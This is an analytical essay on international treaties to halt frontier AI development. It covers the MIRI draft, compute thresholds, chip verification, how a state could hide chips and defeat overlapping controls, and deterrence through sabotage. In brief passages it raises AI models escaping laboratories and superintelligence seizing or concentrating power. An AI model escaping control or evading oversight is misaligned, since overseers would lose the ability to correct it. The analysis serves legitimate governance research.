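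The most important difference between highly enriched uranium and AI chips is in civilian use. The uranium has few peaceful uses, mainly in research reactors and medicine, so an unexplained 25 kilograms is a serious matter wherever inspectors find it, whereas a thousand unexplained H100s might belong to a bank. AI chips are more like centrifuges, which can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and nobody has an equally simple way to distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

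Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Baute calls the analysis of particles wiped from surfaces one of the most effective tools inspectors have. Kelley is more critical because contaminated samples led to false accusations against Iraq. Inspectors have no comparable test for chips, even a flawed one, because a chip keeps no physical trace of what it computed last year. They would have to depend on records made at the time.

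Enforcement is even harder when what is being spread can be copied. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the IAEA found that Khan's network had passed on much of its information electronically, so it could have reached any number of customers. Those customers still had to build centrifuges and enrich uranium, which Libya never managed, whereas a copied AI model is ready to run.

Governments would also have less time to respond to an AI training run than they had with North Korea's nuclear programme. Fourteen years passed between the first evidence against North Korea and its first nuclear test, whereas Huawei's Horinger data centre could finish a very large training run in about five weeks. In 1993, the Security Council took almost six weeks just to respond to the IAEA's report on North Korea.

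Finally, the NPT exempts the five strongest nuclear powers of its time from compulsory inspections, while a treaty on advanced AI would be pointless unless it covered the United States and China. Both can veto any Security Council attempt to punish them, and both would want to keep inspectors away from their models' parameters. Russia and the United States faced a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked with the IAEA on inspecting material from their own weapons. Engineers designed "information barriers", devices that would let inspectors check the material without seeing the secret measurements. Kelley reports that the governments judged the risk of leaks too great and, although they declared the project a success, never used it.

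## A draft treaty with separate measures for firms, groups and states

The fullest plan for a treaty covering both the United States and China is the draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It places limits on developers, chips and researchers, and lets members use force if those limits fail. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build such systems safely, and they want development halted until then.

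An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. A technical body under the council would keep registers of chips, coordinate monitoring and adjust the limits as technology changed. Either country could veto its decisions.

### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

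For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to show the technical body its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

These limits would also apply to organizations much smaller than the big companies. If an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed, as the draft assumes, one chip takes about 2,800 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $5,600 at an illustrative $2 an hour. If Brazil joined the treaty, a university group in São Paulo with a $6,000 training budget would need a Chinese official's signature. At the same rate, the outright ban starts at about $560,000.

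The draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the treaty, many of which are already published, so that nobody can greatly improve them.

### Monitored sites and tracked chips

The treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or linked together, to keep them at a declared site open to inspection. The American rule on rented chips starts at about 47 times that much computing power. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

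Members would have 120 days to register every such cluster. That deadline looks unrealistic, since the draft allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually buy chips from one another. Selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole council, because a factory can go on producing chips for years after its owner has left the treaty. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members.

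Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 chips partly because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. But it could reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on retraining a downloaded model, in 73 days, so a group could break that limit without owning enough chips to have to register.

### Limits on research

Compute limits become less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

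Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They justify their proposed ban partly by the risk of a sudden advance, since the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing the banned research, so a company could not pay a laboratory abroad to do it.

### Sanctions, force and leaving the treaty

If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, the draft treaty would let them sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. A member that used force would have to name its target publicly and state the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

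A single member could decide to attack, and the council would review the decision afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why this is dangerous, since the United States invaded even though inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme.

A state can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, with inspectors watching. This closes the gap North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear plants, but it depends on the departing government to comply. If that government instead seized 100,000 of its own monitored H100s, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days.

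Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft. They also decided against destroying the world's AI chips because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, even though a cheating state might then need a decade to rebuild.

### Who each measure reaches

| Actor | Measures that reach it | Only one measure? |
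|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding developer | Training limits, monitored sites, research ban | |
| Rogue group that needs more than 16 H100-equivalents | Factory tracking, monitored sites | |
| Rogue group that needs 16 or fewer | Research ban | Yes |
| Member state that cheats | Factory tracking, monitored sites, sanctions and force | |
| Member state that leaves | Removal of chips during the notice year, sanctions and force | |
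| Non-member that has to import chips | Refusal of chips, sanctions and force | |
| Non-member that makes its own chips | Sanctions and force | Yes |

The research ban affects the smallest groups only indirectly. Inspectors are unlikely to find a group with a dozen chips, but the group can do less with those chips if nobody publishes better methods. The draft does not stop a group from running a model it has already downloaded.

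Few countries can make their own AI chips, and the draft deals with China, the most important of them, by making it a founder. If China stayed out, other countries could slow its chip industry, as American controls do now, but they could oppose a training run on chips China already owned only with sanctions and force.

### Higher limits in rival proposals

Three other proposals would ban training only above a higher limit, between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. One, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), describes a "Pause Button" made up of technical limits on chips, systems for tracing them, and regulators with the power to act. Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed another. Miotti also worked on an earlier draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, based on a single worldwide limit.

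*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has the highest limit. The essay aims to prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, while encouraging powerful tools. Its example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, the latter being roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Under this proposal, the United States would pause first and could resume if other countries refused to follow.

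Aguirre's limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it would have allowed every training run in Epoch's 2025 data. That makes it much easier to adopt, but it provides a shorter delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need 10^24 in a little over six years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop will take three years. A limit at either level will stay effective only if something slows the research that reduces the compute needed.

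A comment under MIRI's explanation of its thresholds describes an extreme case of this problem. The commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP, a little over a day of computing on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter favors a plan that never requires enforcing one.

### How inspectors could check what chips do

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and leave cameras to show whether any go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say governments could start doing this immediately if data centres let inspectors in. It is much harder to show that the chips are answering users' questions and not training a new model.

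Inspectors could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, which hampers training far more than it hampers a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips connected by fast links to one another but by a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could serve users but would be of little use in a larger training run.

The operator could also declare every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results matched, inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done over the same period. Electricity sensors would help show whether the chips had done undeclared work.

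The low threshold makes this accounting hard. In a 30-day month, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 of them, or 4 percent, so the operator would have to explain more than 96 percent of the chips' time to rule out such a run. Over a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.3 percent. Aguirre's limit would be far easier to check, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would take that site more than three years.

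Chips could eventually keep secure records of their own work or let inspectors switch them off remotely. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to build special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Until such methods work, the MIRI draft would require owners to turn off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

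### The case for overlapping checks

Each of these methods has weaknesses, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each meant to verify compliance by itself. Three of the layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors for things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

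If each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and the layers fail independently, all six will miss it about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6), so the violator has about an 88 percent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is probably fair for a sensor and a whistleblower but less convincing for whistleblowers and interviews, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both.

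Only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could evade the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. They also designed the system to monitor thousands of chips running for months. The MIRI draft starts at 16 chips, and a violation at that scale would involve fewer people and leave less evidence.

### Checking for forbidden research

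Verifying a research ban is harder still, because experiments can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers created about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to register a cluster that size. Researchers can confirm some ideas only with large experiments, though, and those would be easier to notice.

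Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers and considers three kinds of violator. A known company that mostly obeys the law could let software scan its code and let auditors into its offices. Whistleblowers or spies would have to expose a secret state project. Rogue academics would probably make slow progress and might reveal themselves by publishing.

A ban would also deter most people from working on frontier AI. Scher guesses that such work would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can do this work, and governments could keep track of many of them. But if AI systems took over the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

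Under the MIRI draft, members can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must approve by consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each veto inspections on their own territory. Challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state has no right to refuse them. Scher notes that no government has ever requested one under that convention.

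### States that stay outside

The most obvious objection is that a country outside the treaty could build superintelligence while the members waited. Scher and colleagues accept that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

MIRI replies that most outsiders would lack the chips. It expects countries to join because only members could use the coalition's computers and sell AI services in its markets. Members would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from moving abroad and could arrest those who did forbidden work there. The argument is persuasive for most countries, because they cannot make advanced chips and depend on trade with the United States or China.

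MIRI offers the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a country that leaves the treaty, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. MIRI also concedes that years of research outside the treaty might eventually make up for a shortage of chips.

### Lost benefits

The halt would also deprive people of the benefits better AI could bring. Scher and colleagues reply that everyone could keep using today's models, and that the technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it judged safe. They admit the treaty would still sacrifice useful capabilities, hurt financial markets and end the American lead.

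Their argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. They say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Most respondents therefore put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand might reasonably refuse to delay new medicines by decades and prefer a shorter pause. Scher and colleagues agree that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be long enough.

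### Surveillance and abuse of power

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview scientists, follow their careers and place auditors in their workplaces. Scher warns that officials could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greater because China, which already uses its AI rules to control political speech, would share control of the system.

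Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, would have power that nobody could check. That is a serious argument if superintelligence is close. But governments would gain their new powers immediately, while the concentration of power that those powers are meant to prevent might never happen.

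As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could monitor only very large computing projects, use technology that hides private data from inspectors, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The MIRI draft adopts parts of this, but its threshold of 16 chips is far too low to limit monitoring to very large projects.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

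The last objection is that no government wants this treaty. Scher and colleagues said so in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. It also proposes a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, then open secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, with limits coming later.

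The two governments have taken a few small steps in that direction. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May, and officials planned talks for September, the first such dialogue under Trump. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

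Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up minimum safeguards for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

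The most specific promise came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

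The incident channel could be useful if a model escaped from a laboratory in either country. But none of the reported agreements limits training, requires chips to be counted or allows inspections. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

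## How one state could defeat several controls at once

Treaty proposals combine several controls so that a violator who evades one still faces another. This works when the controls fail for different reasons. But a government runs most of the controls inside its own country, so if it decides to break the treaty, it can disable several at once.

Suppose a state signs an agreement like the MIRI draft, registers nearly all of its AI chips and lets inspectors into its data centres. It also keeps 10,000 H100s off the register, at a site that its own officials run. At the illustrative price of $40,000 a chip, they cost $400 million, which is not much for a government willing to break a treaty.

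### What ten thousand chips can do

Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the state keeps them 40 percent busy, the site performs:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate it reaches 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in about three days, and 10^25 in about a month. On Epoch AI's figures, it could match the training run of a typical leading Chinese open-weight model of 2025 in ten days to two weeks. A whole project would take longer, because developers try out many ideas before the final run.

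A more patient state needs fewer chips.

| Level of the ban | Proposal | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | "Pause Button" | 1 month | 800 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | 8 years | 80,000 |

The last column shows the size of the smallest site that inspectors would have to be able to find before they could say that nobody had broken the ban within a year.

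### Looking for the site

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, steering every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. They think today's methods could handle the first two. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt the handful of factories that make advanced chips.

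Finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also draw power on the scale of 100 kilowatts.

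Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection drops sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. The figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

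Clymer's test involved data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did try, outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say this range is very uncertain, but it includes the 80,000 chips that could break even Aguirre's limit within a year. Of the eight plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only Aguirre's essay and the "Pause Button" proposal list no measures for finding hidden sites.

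### A million missing chips

Counting chips gives a rough ceiling on what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, according to which manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to Chinese buyers as a group. It lists smaller cloud companies, scientific laboratories, government-backed projects and firms that buy their own hardware among the owners of the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

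Smuggling may explain much of that million. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, which would be more than half a million H100-equivalents. But the scenario needs only 1 percent of the missing chips, and an inspector who knows who owns them would still not know which building to visit. The large data centres that Epoch has located hold about 15 percent of the world's compute.

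The ceiling is also rising. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and will probably grow at a similar rate in 2026. If the untraced share stays the same, about three million H100-equivalents will be untraced by the end of 2026.

### How safeguards fail together

Nuclear engineers have studied for decades how overlapping safeguards can fail together. A power plant has several pumps for the same job, so that the reactor stays safe if one breaks. But a flood can disable all of them, or a mechanic can make the same mistake on each. When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, has concluded from operating experience that such failures contribute significantly to the loss of safety systems, because they defeat redundancy.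 *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) covers how the regulator should allow for them when it judges how serious a fault is.

Suppose, for illustration, that three AI controls each miss a violation 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If instead a quarter of each control's failures come from one cause that disables all three, that cause alone makes them all miss the violation 5 percent of the time. The remaining failures, which are independent and occur 15 percent of the time for each control, add about 0.3 percentage points. All three controls then miss the violation about 5.3 percent of the time, more than six times as often as when all failures are independent.

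A fourth control of the same kind barely helps. If the controls failed independently, it would cut the joint failure rate from 0.8 to 0.16 percent, but with the shared cause the rate stays at about 5 percent because that cause disables the fourth control too. If the shared cause could not affect the fourth control, and that control also missed 20 percent of violations, the rate would fall to about 1 percent.

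These sums treat the shared cause as bad luck, which is fair when the violator is a company. A company that trains without a licence might escape one check through a clerk's error and another through a careless cloud provider, but it can't arrange for both. A government can arrange for the controls it runs to fail, so once it has decided to cheat, they all fail and the 5 percent in the example rises to nearly 100.

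### One government behind every check

Developer licences and cloud checks both depend on the courts. A chip registry also needs customs officers to record imports, police to search buildings when the records are inconsistent, and electricity companies to report unusual demand. In the scenario, one government runs or commands all of these institutions. Its regulator never asks the site for a licence, its customs records leave out the chips, and its prosecutors have no case to bring. An employee can report the crime to the police, but they work for the government that ordered it.

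The United States has already shown that one decision can legally remove several controls. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he ended the reporting duties on developers and cluster owners and removed the order behind the proposed identity checks on cloud customers.

The two tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten consider manageable also look harder when the host government is the violator. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site only while the host lets them in. Foreign manufacturers can refuse to supply new chips, but China makes its own, and 10,000 H100-equivalents are only a little over 1 percent of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is where a cheating government would have the most opportunity to evade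 controls.

International inspectors do not answer to the state, but they need its cooperation. Under the MIRI draft's dispute procedure, a member that suspects a hidden site asks the other government about it, and that government has five days to explain. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the host can reject individual inspectors, and it does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Ten thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due. Inspectors who arrived later could prove that the chips were undeclared, but the state would already have its model and could copy it freely.

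### Leaving in the open

A state willing to leave the agreement can announce that it no longer accepts the limits and start training on the chips it has declared. Inspectors can then only report what everyone already knows. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they rely on sanctions and force.

Open withdrawal also gives a state far more computing power than a hidden site. With a million declared H100-equivalents, it could perform 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's limit, in about a month, while the 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years. But its rivals would know at once and could resume training themselves. A hidden site therefore suits a state that wants a modest model without setting off a race, while a state that expects to win the race has less reason for secrecy.

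The notice period for leaving a treaty determines how much warning the other members get. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke considers a member that wants to leave because an outsider has bought enough chips to catch up and has begun to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member with a longer notice period could fall behind before it was free to leave. Scher and colleagues are more worried about the state that leaves, and want a year in which to remove or disable its chips. Finke's case is reasonable if outsiders are the main danger, but under a treaty between the United States and China, the members themselves are the greater danger because they hold most of the world's chips.

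Neither period binds a government that ignores it. Finke assumes that members can't shut off each other's chips, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more to a state with a lot of trade to lose, and less to one whose leaders believe that advanced AI would make them independent of other countries. The United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but that legal objection hasn't stopped the country from building nuclear weapons.

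Leaving out the exit clause would not lock members in either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make and end agreements, allows withdrawal in rare cases after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

Detecting a secret breach can lead to open withdrawal. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of missiles indefinitely. The United States ended the treaty by withdrawing in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

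### Watching from outside

The best protection against common-cause failure is to add controls that the state cannot reach. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and foreign intelligence agencies can spy on it. In 1992, American satellite images led the IAEA to North Korea's undeclared buildings. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, meaning spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, as usable within a year. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest that foreign suppliers' records could expose a hidden one.

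Whistleblowers are valuable because the people who run a secret project may be afraid of what they are building. The nuclear treaties don't protect informants from their own governments. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to informants and their families, allow anonymous reports, and cancel any contract that forbids informants to speak. These protections would cover suppliers and contractors as well as employees. Someone who works at a guarded site under a repressive government would still take an enormous risk, and the draft offers no payment for it, partly because payment might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

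Foreign companies that run data centres provide another layer of control. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimate that American companies operate 48 percent of them, measured by investment. Washington could give those companies orders even if the local government objected. A cheating state would presumably not let an American company run its secret site, so this control helps more with the computing a country does openly, and it would end if the government seized the buildings.

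Chip suppliers matter more. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A state without its own chip factories could then not replace the chips in its secret stock as they broke down. But better training methods would make the same stock more useful each year, unless the research ban held.

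However, the outside layers are all weaker against small sites. A smaller data centre buys fewer parts and employs fewer people who might talk. For a site of a few hundred chips, all of these methods are likely to fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent of each other, but that applies better to large sites, where one can catch what the other misses. Outside surveillance therefore does much more to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP than one of 10^24.

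No combination of methods will reach certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides wanted some inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than scientific calculations. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

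Daley's own proposal is a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. A state has less reason to hide a run it is allowed to finish. Daley concedes that the leading country might refuse even this if it expected its lead to become permanent.

### Locking or removing the chips

If enforcement fails because a state controls the chips on its territory, governments could change who controls the chips. Scher and colleagues mention placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. They also suggest locking chips so that they stop working without regular approval from several governments. If a state left, the others would stop approving its chips.

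These locks would work even at a hidden site, because the chips there would still stop when their approval ran out. No other measure here works against both secret breaches and open withdrawal. But the chips already in use do not have such locks. Owners could refuse to install new firmware, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the security on today's chips would hold out against a state. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the locks out, unless foreign inspectors watched its factories.

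Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories. Destroying them would be the most thorough remedy for open withdrawal, because a state that left would first have to rebuild the industry. It would do less about the hidden site, because a state gains more by keeping chips back when fewer remain elsewhere. Ten thousand H100s are an insignificant share of the world's computing power today, but they might be the largest AI cluster in existence if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

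### The threat of sabotage

Other researchers would rely on fear of retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation in which any state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because neither would survive it. If the threat is credible, no state starts such a project, so no attack is needed.

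*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It suggests that, without a treaty, governments might drift into threatening each other in this way. Precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Such threats can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

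A threat of sabotage works well against a state that withdraws openly, because its rivals know where its declared data centres are and it has billions of dollars of equipment to lose.

Sabotage does much less about a hidden site, since nobody can sabotage a building they have not found. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues mainly that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that rivals must recognise dangerous progress early enough that stopping it can still prevent smarter-than-human AI. In the scenario, they have about a month to stop a run of 10^25 FLOP, counted from the day the run begins rather than the day they hear of it. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

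Inspection and sabotage therefore both fail if nobody finds a secret project's site in time. A government that adds threats of sabotage to a treaty may wrongly believe it has two independent defences.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends deterrence by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It argues that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is better to agree on measures that make the threats less dangerous. The prediction that states would make such threats is believable, especially after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but it doesn't show that the threats would be stable.

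*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because it would slow both sides down, but says it becomes dangerous if developers make their projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and leaders would have to choose, perhaps within days and on incomplete evidence, between bombing another nuclear power and letting its project finish.

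A treaty could make that choice more tempting, because the register of data centres that inspectors need would also be a list of targets. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare largely because the access that reassures a rival also shows it where to strike. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to keep some chips off the register from the start.
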